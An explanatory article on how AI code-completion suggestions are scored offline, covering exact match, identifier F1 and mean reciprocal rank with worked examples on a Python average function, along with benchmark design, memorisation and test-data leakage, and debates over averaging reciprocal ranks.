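# Exact match, MRR, BLEU and edit similarity as scores for AI code completion

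## How a code suggestion is tested against real code

Code completion is a feature of programming editors that suggests the next piece of code as a developer types. Early versions offered a menu of names. Current ones use a language model (a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how it continues) and can suggest a whole line or several. Researchers mostly test these suggestions without a developer present. They take existing code, hide a piece of it, ask the model to fill the gap, and compare the result with the original to calculate a score.

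Exact match, mean reciprocal rank (MRR), BLEU and edit similarity are among the most common measures of code completion, according to a systematic review that Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026) drew on in *Green AI* to study how much energy completion models use. The review also lists top-k accuracy, the share of test cases in which the hidden code is among the model's first k suggestions. The four scores reward different things, partly because they came into use with two different kinds of editor.

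### A menu or a line of grey text

The older interface is a drop-down list. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, typing a dot after a name opens a list of what could follow it. According to VS Code's *IntelliSense* documentation, the list narrows as the developer keeps typing, the editor pre-selects the first entry, and Tab or Enter inserts it.

The order of such a list matters because, as Svyatkovskiy, Zhao and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Pythia*, scrolling through a long alphabetical list is often slower than typing the name in full. For example, a developer who wants `torch.ones`, from the machine-learning library PyTorch, first sees `Argument`, `ArgumentSpec`, `Block` and many other unwanted names. Their system, which Microsoft deployed in VS Code, put the method calls that a neural network rated most probable at the top. They scored it by top-5 accuracy, and on open-source Python code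 the right call was among the first five entries 92% of the time. Suggestions can be ranked the same way for any token, meaning a unit of code such as a name, bracket or operator. *Maybe Deep Neural Networks are the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code* (2019) describes a search procedure that returns the k most probable next tokens in order. MRR suits such lists because it measures how far down the right answer sits.

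Newer completion interfaces show little or no list of suggestions. *IntelliCode Compose* (Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues, 2020) describes how most editors completed either a method's name or its arguments, so a developer who had picked a method from the menu still had to work out what to put between the brackets. The tool it presents predicted the whole rest of the line, and the paper reports its quality as edit similarity, since an answer's rank means little when the editor shows only one answer.

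GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, now works this way inside the same editor. According to VS Code's documentation, it shows a suggestion as dimmed "ghost text" at the cursor, which can be the rest of the current line or a whole block. The developer can press Tab to accept the suggestion, accept only the next word or line, or press Escape to dismiss it. Hovering over the text shows alternatives if Copilot has any.

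Copilot can also rewrite existing code near the cursor or elsewhere, for instance by changing every use of a variable after the developer renames it once. Completion at the cursor still accounts for more than 70% of the opportunities to suggest an edit, according to Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). The four scores fit completion at the cursor most naturally, because the model supplies missing code at one known place.

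### Hiding a piece of a file

Suppose a finished Python file contains this function, which computes an average:

```python
def average(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

A tester deletes the second line and gives the model the rest of the file, called the context. The deleted line, `return sum(values) / len(values)`, is the reference (many papers call it the "ground truth"), and the model's proposed replacement is the suggestion. The tester repeats this over thousands of files and averages the scores.

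The version that many later papers copy comes from Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeXGLUE*, a collection of benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases for comparing models). For Python, they took 10,000 files from GitHub and picked one line at random from each, with context covering at least 15% of the file. The context averages 489 tokens and the answer 6.56. Their Java set has 3,000 cases, with answers averaging 10.49 tokens. The answer can be only part of a line. In the example they print, the context stops just after `in` in a `for` statement, and the model has to produce the rest. They also removed comments from the files and emptied any string longer than 15 characters. This removes some hints a developer's real file would contain, and it means the model never has to predict the wording of an error message.

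Testers can hide more or less than a line, and the amount changes the difficulty enormously. Ciniselli, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Transformer Models for Code Completion*, observed that most earlier work had tested only the next token. They tried three sizes of gap in Java code:

- For token completion they deleted the last few tokens of a line, choosing the number at random up to a limit of ten.
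- For constructs they deleted one meaningful unit, such as the whole condition of an `if` statement or all the arguments of a call.
- For block completion they deleted everything between a pair of curly brackets, provided it came to no more than two statements. That limit excluded 49.29% of the blocks, so even their hardest test left out the long ones.

Their best model reproduced the hidden code perfectly in about 69% of the easiest cases and about 29% of the blocks. Models have improved a great deal since, but the slope is worth remembering when reading any published score: a longer gap gives the model more places to depart from the reference. A figure for next-token completion and a figure for blocks are not comparable, even under the same metric. (In the `average` function the `return` line is the entire body, so a line test and a block test happen to coincide.)

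One of the models Ciniselli and colleagues used, in its standard form, needed a separate blank for every missing token, and the number of blanks revealed the length of the answer. Developers don't tell the editor in advance how many tokens to write, so the researchers retrained the model to fill a single blank of unknown length.

Tests also differ in how much context the model receives. Alizadeh and colleagues distinguish left-to-right completion, where the model sees only the code before the gap, from fill-in-the-middle completion, where it sees the code on both sides. Fill-in-the-middle is closer to everyday editing, since developers insert code into existing files at least as naturally as they add to the end. Some tests also include context from other files. RepoBench, one of the two benchmarks Alizadeh and colleagues used, covers next-line prediction in multi-file projects, with contexts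 from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. In its hardest cases, the model must predict the line where a file first uses something from another file.

Testing on a random line in a finished file is still rather artificial. Developers pause in the middle of words, and when they first write a line, the code that depends on it often doesn't exist yet. Two papers try to get closer to real use. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) cut 999 statements at a random character, to imitate a request that arrives mid-typing, and tested each with and without the code after the cut. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of the programming language Pharo, used projects' saved histories to find code that developers had newly added in each change, and hid 3 to 10 tokens at the end of it. This produced 2,185 cases in which the gap is where a developer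 had been writing.

### The programmer's code as the right answer

All four scores assume that the code the programmer wrote is the right answer, and that a suggestion is good insofar as it resembles that code. This is sometimes false, because programmers can write the same calculation in several ways, and the way they chose may contain a bug. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) uses exact match because the earlier systems in its comparison had used it, but acknowledges that the score gives no partial credit to suggestions that are correct but look different. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of textual comparison in general, and adds that it offers little evidence on whether the code would build or fit with the rest of a project.

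Alizadeh and colleagues defend the assumption that a good suggestion for code inside a large project resembles the reference. The model has many examples of how the project names things, so it is fair to expect it to use the same names. They also argue that a suggestion close to the reference can be useful even when it's wrong, because the developer can repair it instead of typing everything. The first argument works well for names but is weaker when two differently structured lines would both suit the project, because the reference is then only one of several good answers.

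Another way to test a suggestion is to run the code. A completed program is functionally correct if it passes its unit tests, which are short programs that call a function with known inputs and check the result. A test for `average` might call it with 1 and 2 and expect 1.5, and any code that returns 1.5 passes, however it is written. The Copilot developers do this with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises that come with tests. They remove a single line, several lines or a random span from the existing code, let the model fill the gap, and run the tests.

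That works because each exercise is small and self-contained. A line from a real project usually needs the whole project around it, with the right packages, system libraries and sometimes a running database. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes how these requirements can surface one at a time, as when installing a package reveals a missing compiler, and fixing the compiler reveals a missing library. On 200 public Python projects, the researchers' own system built a working environment for 81.0%, and Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, did so for 71.5%. The researchers deliberately favoured projects that an agent could not set up in ten steps, so an average project is probably easier. However, all the files in these projects are public, and an outside tester may not have the files for a private project, let alone the servers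 the program talks to. An unfinished project may not run, or may have no test that reaches the line in question.

For single lines, testers usually compare text instead of running the code. Alizadeh and colleagues ran unit tests on small self-contained problems but compared text on RepoBench, because building every project would have severely limited the scale of the work. Yang and colleagues list fourteen earlier benchmarks, twelve of which run the code. The other two, CrossCodeEval and M2RC-Eval, compare text. They are the only two devoted to completing individual statements, and each has around 10,000 cases.

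Running unit tests and comparing text are both forms of offline evaluation, which scores stored cases without a developer taking part. Online evaluation records what developers do with suggestions in a live editor, such as how many they accept. Offline tests are common because they are cheap and easy to repeat. *Evaluating Code Recommender Systems* (Borst and Sobernig, 2026) reviewed 405 papers from 2017 to 2024 on tools that recommend code, including completion tools, and counted 497 evaluations. Of these, 70.0% were purely offline and 1.6% were online. The rest were laboratory studies with users, or offline tests in which people had judged or helped prepare the material. A score from a stored test set is therefore nearly always a prediction of usefulness, and the accuracy of that prediction has to be tested separately. The Copilot developers use offline scores to narrow down candidate models,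 then try the remaining ones on randomly chosen users for five days or more, because in their experience offline results do not perfectly predict live results.

### Six suggestions for one line

The `average` function is small enough to work out every score by hand. The reference, `return sum(values) / len(values)`, adds up the numbers in a list and divides by how many there are. It has 32 characters, including spaces, and ten code tokens: `return`, `sum`, `(`, `values`, `)`, `/`, `len`, `(`, `values` and `)`. Here are six suggestions a model might make.

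1. `return sum(values) / len(values)` is the reference, character for character.
2. `return sum(values)/len(values)` has the same ten tokens without the spaces around the slash. Python ignores those spaces, so the program behaves identically.
3. `return sum(values) / len(value)` lacks one letter. Nothing called `value` exists in the file, so the program crashes when it reaches this line.
4. `return sum(values) // len(values)` has one slash too many. In Python the double slash divides and rounds down, so the average of 1 and 2 comes out as 1. The average of 2 and 4 still comes out as 3, and a unit test that tried only those two numbers would miss the bug.
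5. `return mean(values)` looks quite unlike the reference and is right if `mean` is available, say because the file imports it from Python's `statistics` module. If it isn't, this line crashes too.
6. `return sum(values)` is a correct start that stops early. A developer could accept it and type the division. Left alone, it runs without complaint and returns the total, 3 for the numbers 1 and 2.

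## Exact-match accuracy: the share of suggestions that need no change

Exact match (EM) is 1 if the suggestion equals the reference after some clean-up, and 0 otherwise. Exact-match accuracy is the average over all test cases, so a model that reproduces the hidden line in 480 of 1,600 cases scores 30%. The comparison is easy to program, but researchers make different choices, mostly about the clean-up.

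### Where a suggestion ends, and which spaces count

A language model keeps generating until it produces a stop marker or reaches a length limit, usually around 50 tokens in these tests. When filling the gap in `average`, a model might write the correct line and then begin a second function. The whole output wouldn't match the reference, so testers cut off the extra text before comparing the two.

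*Dataflow-Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Repository-Level Code Completion* (Cheng, Wu and Hu, 2024) keeps the first line of the output. *CARET* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the first line that isn't a comment. If a model writes `# arithmetic mean` and then the correct `return` line, it scores 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second. *CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cuts Python at the end of a statement. It adds the generated tokens one at a time until the code is grammatically valid and the next token is a line break, so a call that spans three lines stays whole. It trims the reference the same way, since trimming only one side can make identical code look different.

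Chat models add another problem, because they tend to put extra text around the code. Cheng and his co-authors tried GPT-4 on 50 cases. In one set-up, 34 of the answers were in the wrong format, for instance with an introductory sentence, and exact match was 12%. In another, only five were in the wrong format, and exact match was 42%. The two set-ups also differed in which code they supplied from the rest of the project, but formatting probably accounts for much of the gap.

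Suggestion 2, `return sum(values)/len(values)`, scores 0 on a character-by-character comparison because the reference has a space on each side of the slash. Stripping spaces from both ends or squeezing each run of spaces into one doesn't change the score. Suggestion 2 scores 1 only if the tester deletes every space from both strings or compares them as lists of tokens. Comparing tokens is safer, because deleting every space would also accept `returnsum(values) / len(values)`, which calls a function that doesn't exist. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* gives its rule as "whitespace normalization", which could mean any of these methods. Suggestion 1 scores 1 under all of them.

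### What a 1 and a 0 mean

A score of 1 means the developer could accept the suggestion without changing it, so exact match is easy to interpret. At 40%, accepting the suggestion would have produced the programmer's own code in 40 of every 100 test cases. A score of 0 is much less informative, because a line of random characters would get the same 0 as Suggestion 3, which is missing only one letter.

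Most suggestions that score 0 start well. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* compared each failed suggestion with its reference, position by position. More than 91% of the characters matched over the first 5% of the reference, but only 7 to 9% matched over the last 5%. This method probably exaggerates the drop, because one extra character early on pushes everything after it out of line. The unbroken correct stretch at the start still averaged 38 to 46% of the reference, depending on how the system had divided the project's files for searching. Edit similarity gives these suggestions partial credit.

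### Longer code, lower scores

A single wrong token makes the match fail, so longer completions are less likely to match. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It gets all $n$ tokens right with probability $0.95^n$, which is 77% for five tokens, 60% for ten, 36% for twenty and 21% for thirty. The hidden line in `average` has ten tokens, so this model would miss it about 40% of the time.

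Real tokens depend on each other. When a function name is wrong, its arguments are usually wrong too, while the closing bracket is nearly certain once the name is right. Errors therefore cluster in the same lines, and exact-match scores fall more slowly than the formula predicts for the same token accuracy.

The usual training objective raises the probability of each correct next token given correct preceding tokens, but in a test the model continues from its own output, including its mistakes. Cherniuk, Sushko and colleagues (*CoRoVA*, 2025) found that this objective correlated only weakly with exact match when they trained a component that compresses code from other files. They added a second objective that directly rewards the exact match and edit similarity of the complete output.

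Reference length also makes a pooled average hard to interpret. The same 0.95 model scores 73% on a test set where 90% of the references have five tokens and 10% have twenty, but 40% when those proportions are reversed.

The same model can have different exact-match scores on different published benchmarks. Cheng and his co-authors tested StarCoder, a model with 15.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on two sets of Python cases. It matched the reference exactly in 46.5% of cases on their own set, ReccEval, where references average 8.6 tokens, and in 34.7% on CrossCodeEval, where they average 13.2. They give reference length as one reason for the gap. Another is that every CrossCodeEval case stops just after a dot, whereas many ReccEval cases stop partway through a name, so the prompt already contains its first letters.

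A single benchmark can also mix short and long completions. *M2RC-Eval* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tests models on filling in hidden pieces of code in 18 languages, and 30% of its reference answers are two lines or longer. A model's average score can rise because it got better at short pieces but not at longer ones. Scores by length, with the number of cases in each group, would show this.

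### Good suggestions that score 0, and bad ones that score 1

Suggestion 5, `return mean(values)`, is correct if the file imports `mean`, but it scores 0. Wang and colleagues argue that such errors matter less for single lines, because a statement has far fewer equivalent forms than a whole function. Their test on function bodies supports this. They had a small model write ten versions of each of 455 functions, and in 96% of cases no two versions were the same. Many were surely wrong, but even the correct ones would rarely have matched the reference. *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced RepoEval, a benchmark that uses exact match for lines and for API calls (here, calls to functions the project defines) and unit tests for function bodies.

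Some lines contain wording that nobody could predict. If the programmer wrote `raise ValueError("values must not be empty")`, a model that writes "values is empty" scores 0 even though its message describes the same error. Comments are even harder to predict. Lu and colleagues removed comments and emptied long strings for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues left out comment lines and any line shorter than five tokens. But Liu and colleagues include "Comments and Documentation" among their eleven categories of hidden code, so even an excellent model would fall well short of 100%.

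Benchmark builders also remove easy cases. Ding and colleagues kept only statements that use something from another file in the project, then deleted every case that a small model could match from the current file alone. StarCoder scored 8.8% on the remaining Python cases when given only the current file. That score reflects how hard the selected lines are, and a developer using the same model would see many more matches on ordinary code.

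A suggestion can also score 1 and be wrong if it repeats the programmer's bug. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), a study of models completing bug-prone code, models had reused as many as 82.61% of the bugs from their training data.

### Comparing only the names

Two less strict versions of exact match compare identifiers (the names of variables, functions and classes) and ignore operators, numbers and punctuation. They test whether the model chose the right parts of the project to use.

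The tester first extracts the identifiers in order. For the `average` line they are `sum`, `values`, `len`, `values`. Identifier exact match is 1 if the suggestion has the same names in the same order. Identifier F1 ignores order and repetition. It combines precision (the share of the suggestion's names that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's names that occur in the suggestion):

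$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suggestion 6, `return sum(values)`, uses two names, both in the reference, so its precision is 1. It has two of the reference's three distinct names, so its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.8.

| Suggestion | EM, characters | EM, tokens | Identifier EM | Identifier F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `return sum(values) / len(values)` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
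| 2. `return sum(values)/len(values)` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3. `return sum(values) / len(value)` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 4. `return sum(values) // len(values)` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5. `return mean(values)` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 6. `return sum(values)` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Suggestion 4, which rounds the average down, gets the maximum on both identifier scores, while Suggestion 5, which may be correct, gets the lowest F1 of the six. Identifier scores are useful for checking whether a model uses a project's names correctly, but they are a poor measure of whether the line works.

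In the CrossCodeEval test where StarCoder scored 34.7% on exact match, it scored 45.6% on identifier exact match. So in about 11% of cases, it had every name right and in order but something else differed, such as an operator, a literal value or the spacing.

### Current scores

The 2026 experiments in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* cover four models of 6 to 9 billion parameters on RepoEval. The models saw the code on both sides of the gap plus code from other files, and the researchers normalised whitespace before comparing. These are the averages for the best of the four ways of dividing up the project's files:

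| Model | Released | EM on lines | EM on API calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder-8B | May 2025 | 58.9% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | September 2024 | 57.1% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 56.4% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | November 2023 | 55.2% | 44.2% |

These are small models, and the largest current ones may do considerably better.

Wang and colleagues ran the same DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on RepoEval's lines. It scored 33.1% with an ordinary keyword search for related code and 43.9% with their own method, which samples ten suggestions and picks one. The 33.1% is 22 points below the score in the table, most likely because they gave the model only the code before the gap. Their prompts and clean-up rule also differed, so a published exact-match score means little without the set-up.

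Scores on company code are in a similar range. In *CIDR* (2026), which presents a dataset of industrial source code, a base model matched the next line in 27.3% of TypeScript cases and 45.7% of JavaScript cases. On Python, the base model scored 42.0% and an adapted version scored 40.3%. With 300 cases per language, that drop is five lines, too few to tell whether the model got worse.

### Lines the model has seen before

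A model may reproduce the hidden line from memory if the line was in its training data. RepoEval contains only projects created from 2022 onwards, because the models that Zhang and colleagues tested had trained on data up to 2021. That cutoff doesn't rule out memorisation by newer models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that memorisation could inflate their absolute scores, but argue that it wouldn't inflate the differences between methods that use the same model. That seems right, although lines that a model recalls under every method leave less room for a difference to appear. Memorisation could still distort a comparison between two models.

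*LessLeak-Bench* (2025) covers 83 software engineering benchmarks and reports average leakage of 4.8% for Python, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. At the Python rate, a model that matched half of the unseen lines and recalled every leaked one would score 52.4% instead of 50%. But some benchmarks have far more leakage than the average, and StarCoder-7b passed the tests 4.9 times as often on leaked problems as on the others.

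Newer models also leak test data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for this by letting models continue past the end of an answer and checking whether they wrote out further questions from the same test set with the reference answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval this way, or about 15 of the exercises that the Copilot developers used to make their fill-in-the-middle tests.

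Memorised code doesn't always raise a score. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could continue code from 56 of the projects almost word for word. Its pass rate on those projects was 4.6 points lower than on the rest, though the uncertainty interval for the difference included zero. Memorisation probably inflates exact match more than test pass rates, because a line recalled verbatim matches the reference.

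It is also hard to tell memorisation from good prediction. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compared a model trained on certain functions with one that was not, and the second model also reproduced many of them nearly verbatim, because some code is predictable. In *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), Djiré, Barr and colleagues made small changes to the prompt and measured how sharply the answers got worse, on the theory that memorised answers are more fragile. Their eight models' answers showed little fragility on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs that researchers often suspect has leaked into training data.

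CrossCodeEval's projects date from March to June 2023, so later models could have trained on them. Its exact-match scores give a rough check for memorisation. Without code from other files, Qwen3.5-9B matched only 2.4% of the Python cases, against 10.4% for the older DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. If the newer model had memorised many of the cases, it would have scored higher.

Benchmark builders can filter out some leaked cases. *MHRC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of hardware design code, dropped any test file whose digital fingerprint also occurred in its training set. A copy with one renamed variable isn't caught because its fingerprint is different, and the check can't cover whatever the model had trained on before.

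The answer can also leak through the context. *SpecAgent* (2025) describes benchmarks that delete a function but leave the code that calls it, including its tests, elsewhere in the project. A search tool finds those calls and passes them to the model, although in real work nobody would have written them yet. Ding and colleagues prevent the most obvious case by dropping any example whose reference appears word for word in another file of the project.

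## Mean reciprocal rank: how high the right answer sits in a list

Exact match scores one suggestion at a time. A drop-down menu offers many, and a right answer in second place is still easy to reach. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives partial credit for it. For each test case, the tester finds the rank of the reference, meaning its position in the model's ordered list, and divides 1 by that rank. First place earns 1, second place 0.5, third place 0.333 and tenth place 0.1. MRR is the average over all $N$ test cases:

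$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

A case scores 0 if the reference is not in the list. Testers usually read the list only to a fixed depth, written after an @ sign, so MRR@10 ignores everything below tenth place. They compare entries with the reference by exact match, normally on a single token.

The score depends on the cut-off and the number of candidates. A reference in fourth place earns 0.25 under MRR@10 and nothing under MRR@3. *Improving Code Autocompletion with Transfer Learning* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested models at Facebook that ranked the names an editor had already identified as valid at the cursor. The lists averaged 99.5 candidates for Hack, Facebook's own programming language, and 26.3 for Python. Randomly ordering 26 candidates would give an average MRR@3 of about 0.07, compared with less than 0.02 for 100 candidates, so the same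 score is harder to reach in Hack.

### From quiz questions to source code

Completion researchers took MRR from tests of search and question-answering systems. The best-known early use was in 1999 at TREC-8, a text-retrieval conference run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In NIST's *Proceedings* (1999), Ellen Voorhees and Dawn Tice described the conference's question-answering test as the first large-scale evaluation of systems that return answers instead of documents. Each system received 200 factual questions and could give up to five ranked answers to each, so its score on a question could only be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 or 0.

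NIST's *Reciprocal Rank*, a slide from the conference, lists what the organisers liked and disliked about the measure. They liked that it averages well and copes with missing answers. They disliked that it gives a system no credit for finding several correct answers or for recognising when it doesn't know. The first drawback hardly matters for code completion, where each test case has one reference, but the second matters more because a code editor can choose to show nothing.

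By the late 2010s MRR was a standard score for next-token completion. Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017), in *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?*, had models predict every token in Java files from the ones before it. Their best model counted how often short runs of tokens occurred, with separate counts for the current file, its folder and the wider project. Its MRR was 78.8% when it could use all the other files in the project. Kim, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Code Prediction by Feeding Trees to Transformers*, designed their model to put the right token at or near the top of the list, where autocomplete helps most.

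A model that ranks the right answer first in half of the cases and misses completely in the other half has an MRR of 0.5, the same as a model that always ranks it second. People often misread the score as an average position. Hellendoorn and Devanbu explained an MRR of 0.5 as meaning that the right token is at position 2 on average, and one of the 1999 teams explained its score of 0.281 as a correct answer in about fourth place. That team's system could have scored 0.28 by answering 56 of the 200 questions correctly at the first attempt and failing on the rest.

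MRR puts limits on top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the first suggestion is right. Top-1 accuracy can't be higher than MRR, and it can't be lower than twice the MRR minus 1, its value when every reference that isn't first is second. For Hellendoorn and Devanbu's MRR of 78.8%, top-1 accuracy is between 57.6% and 78.8%. For an MRR of 0.5, it is between 0 and 0.5.

### Two models and one line of grey text

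Suppose two models are tested on the same three cases. Model X ranks the reference completion first in one case and third in another, and omits it from its list in the last. Model Y ranks it second in all three.

| Model | Rank of the reference | Top-1 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 3, absent | 0.333 | 0.667 | (1 + 0.333 + 0) / 3 = 0.444 |
| Y | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 1 | (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5 |

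Y has the higher MRR, and it may well be the better model for a menu. Its user presses the down arrow once each time, while X's user has to type one of the three names in full. But an editor that shows a single suggestion in grey text uses only the first entry, which is right a third of the time for X and never for Y.

The reason lies in how MRR combines top-k accuracies. *Maybe Deep Neural Networks are the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code* describes MRR, in simplified terms, as an average of top-k accuracy over different values of k. It is a weighted average. If $A_k$ is top-k accuracy and $K$ is the cut-off, then

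$$\text{MRR@}K = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{A_k}{k(k+1)} + \frac{A_K}{K}$$

With a cut-off of 10, top-1 accuracy has a weight of 1/2, top-2 accuracy 1/6 and top-3 accuracy 1/12, and the remaining quarter is spread over $A_4$ to $A_{10}$. Y's whole score comes from the terms after the first, which don't matter when the editor shows one suggestion. With a cut-off of 1, only $A_1$ is left, so MRR@1 equals top-1 accuracy. It also equals exact-match accuracy if the tester uses the same clean-up rules for both scores.

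### Is second place worth half?

Mean reciprocal rank models a reader who goes down the list from the top and stops at the first right answer. It treats a right answer in second place as worth half as much as one in first place, so falling from first to second lowers a query's score by 0.5, the same amount as falling from second place to being absent.

Reciprocal rank gives a correct answer in second place half the credit of one in first. For a menu, that seems too harsh, because pressing the down arrow once is much less trouble than typing a long method name. For grey text it is too generous, since a suggestion the developer doesn't see is worth nothing, or very little if the editor offers alternatives on request. The 1999 question-answering test used the same scoring, but reading five short answers is different from typing code.

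Information-retrieval researchers have argued for years about whether to average reciprocal ranks. Fuhr (2017), in *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, objected that the score changes by unequal steps from one rank to the next, so it gives only an order. He argued that such scores allow a median but not a mean, and that medians would tie in most cases. In his example, system A finds the answer at ranks 1, 2 and 4, and system B finds it at rank 2 every time. A's average rank is worse (2.33 against 2), but its MRR is better (0.58 against 0.5). He recommended averaging the ranks themselves.

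An answer missing from the list has no rank to average. The tester would have to invent one for Model X's third case, and the choice could decide the comparison. X would average 2.67 if the missing answer counted as rank 4, and 34.67 if it counted as rank 100. Reciprocal rank avoids this problem because it scores a missing answer as 0, which is close to 1 divided by any very large rank.

Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, defended MRR by comparing it to averaging professors' salaries. Researchers can average salaries even if the pay grades are unevenly spaced, although they can't average the job titles themselves, such as "assistant professor" and "full professor". Similarly, he argued, they may average 1/rank if it plausibly reflects how much the user benefits. Fuhr and his co-authors would allow an average only if the possible scores are evenly spaced. The organisers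 of the 2023 European Conference on Information Retrieval repeated the objection to MRR in guidelines they sent to senior reviewers.

Moffat's view seems more reasonable, since people average unevenly spaced quantities all the time. But the tester still has to justify scoring second place at half of first, and can't do so for an editor that shows only one suggestion. Under either view, top-1 accuracy is the better score for grey text.

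MRR can also be poor at separating good models, a weakness that Diaz (2023, *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation*) raised for ranking tasks in general. Two models get the same score on any case where both put the reference first. Strong models do this in most cases, so their MRRs differ only because of the few harder ones.

### Brackets are easy and names are hard

Next-token tests usually have the model predict every token in a file, including tokens developers don't need help with. Only four of the ten tokens in the `average` reference are names. A model that ranks the right token first for the other six but never lists the right name has an MRR of 0.6.

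*When Code Completion Fails* (Hellendoorn, Proksch and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this matters, using recordings of programmers working in C# in Visual Studio. The recordings contained nearly 200,000 uses of the completion menu, and developers inserted a suggestion in about 24% of them. After dropping cases with missing information, the researchers had 15,245 real completions by 66 developers. For each one, they rebuilt the file as it stood at that moment and had several models predict the name the developer had chosen. For comparison, they also had the models predict tokens removed at random from the same files.

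Of the random tokens, 57.1% were punctuation and 32.1% were names, whereas every real completion was a name. Their strongest model was a "dynamic" n-gram model, which predicts the next token by counting short runs of tokens (n-grams), including those in the current file, in other files the developer had recently edited and in earlier completions. Its MRR was 89.6% on punctuation and 67.4% on names among the random tokens. A "static" version learned only from other projects. Weighting the MRR for each kind of token by how often that kind occurs gives the first row of this table.

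| What the model had to predict | Static model, MRR | Dynamic model, MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens of every kind | about 45% | about 81% |
| Random names | 15.8% | 67.4% |
| Names that developers had completed | 14.9% | 43.5% |

Leaving out punctuation and keywords explains nearly all of the static model's drop. The dynamic model has a second drop, from 67.4% to 43.5%, because the names developers looked up were harder to predict than names picked at random. Random samples include many local variables and class names, but developers mostly used the menu for method calls. More than a quarter of their completions were calls to methods defined in the same project, and the dynamic model's MRR on those calls was 31%.

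On the real completions, the dynamic model ranked the right name first 32.7% of the time and in its top ten 63.6% of the time. Its MRR of 43.5% somewhat overstates how often a user would get the right name in an editor that shows one suggestion.

Hellendoorn and colleagues also measured how long each completion took. Half took less than a second. The slowest 10% took at least 3.76 seconds and accounted for more than half of the total time developers spent in the menu. On the slow completions, the best model's MRR was about 19%. An average that counts every completion equally hides this low score, because the model does best where the developer needs the least help. Duration is a rough measure of need, though. Some developers are slower than others, and all the factors the researchers identified explained only 26.3% of the variation in time.

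The real completions also include only names that Visual Studio's menu offered and the developer accepted, so cases where the menu failed are missing. Current language models are far stronger than these 2019 models and would score higher in every row of the table. The difference between punctuation and names probably remains, since a closing bracket follows from the code before it, while a method name often depends on what the developer wants to do.

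In another test, the researchers made the dynamic model offer a suggestion only when it gave its first choice a probability of at least 10%. Its suggestions were then right 94% of the time, but it supplied the right name for only 14% of all completions. Under MRR, every completion where it offered nothing would score 0. A developer who dislikes interruptions might still prefer this cautious version to one that always guesses. Designers of later editors that show suggestions as grey text face the same choice.

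### Scoring each kind of token separately

One remedy is to score each kind of token separately. Kim and colleagues reported MRR for four categories: attributes, numeric constants, variable or module names, and parameter names. Le, Rashidi and Andrzejak (2021), in *A Methodology for Refined Evaluation of ML-based Code Completion Approaches*, considered those categories too crude and hard to reuse. They proposed the Code Token Type Taxonomy (CT3), which describes each token in five ways:

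- Syntax type is the token's role in the code, such as a variable, a method call or a keyword. There are 19 types for Python.
- Context is the structure around the token, such as a loop, a condition or a `return` statement.
- Origin is where the name was defined: in the same file, in Python itself, in the standard library or in an external package.
- Length is short for up to 3 characters, medium for 4 to 10 and long for more.
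- Frequency is how often the token occurs compared with others in the file.

In the `average` function, `values` is a medium-length variable from the same file, and `len` is a short built-in Python function. Both are inside a `return` statement. A program assigns these labels, and the tester can then calculate MRR, top-1 accuracy or any other score for each group.

Le and colleagues used CT3 to compare two versions of one model on Python code. One could produce only words from a fixed list, while the other built words from smaller pieces and so could write names it had never seen. Overall accuracy rose from 66.9% to 71.2%, a relative gain of 6.5%. The gain was 34.1% for variables and 41.7% for literals (values written directly into the code, such as numbers and strings), and accuracy on long tokens more than doubled, to about 32%. The overall gain was smaller because the second version barely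 improved on more than half of the test items, which were mostly internal nodes of the program's syntax tree that developers never type.

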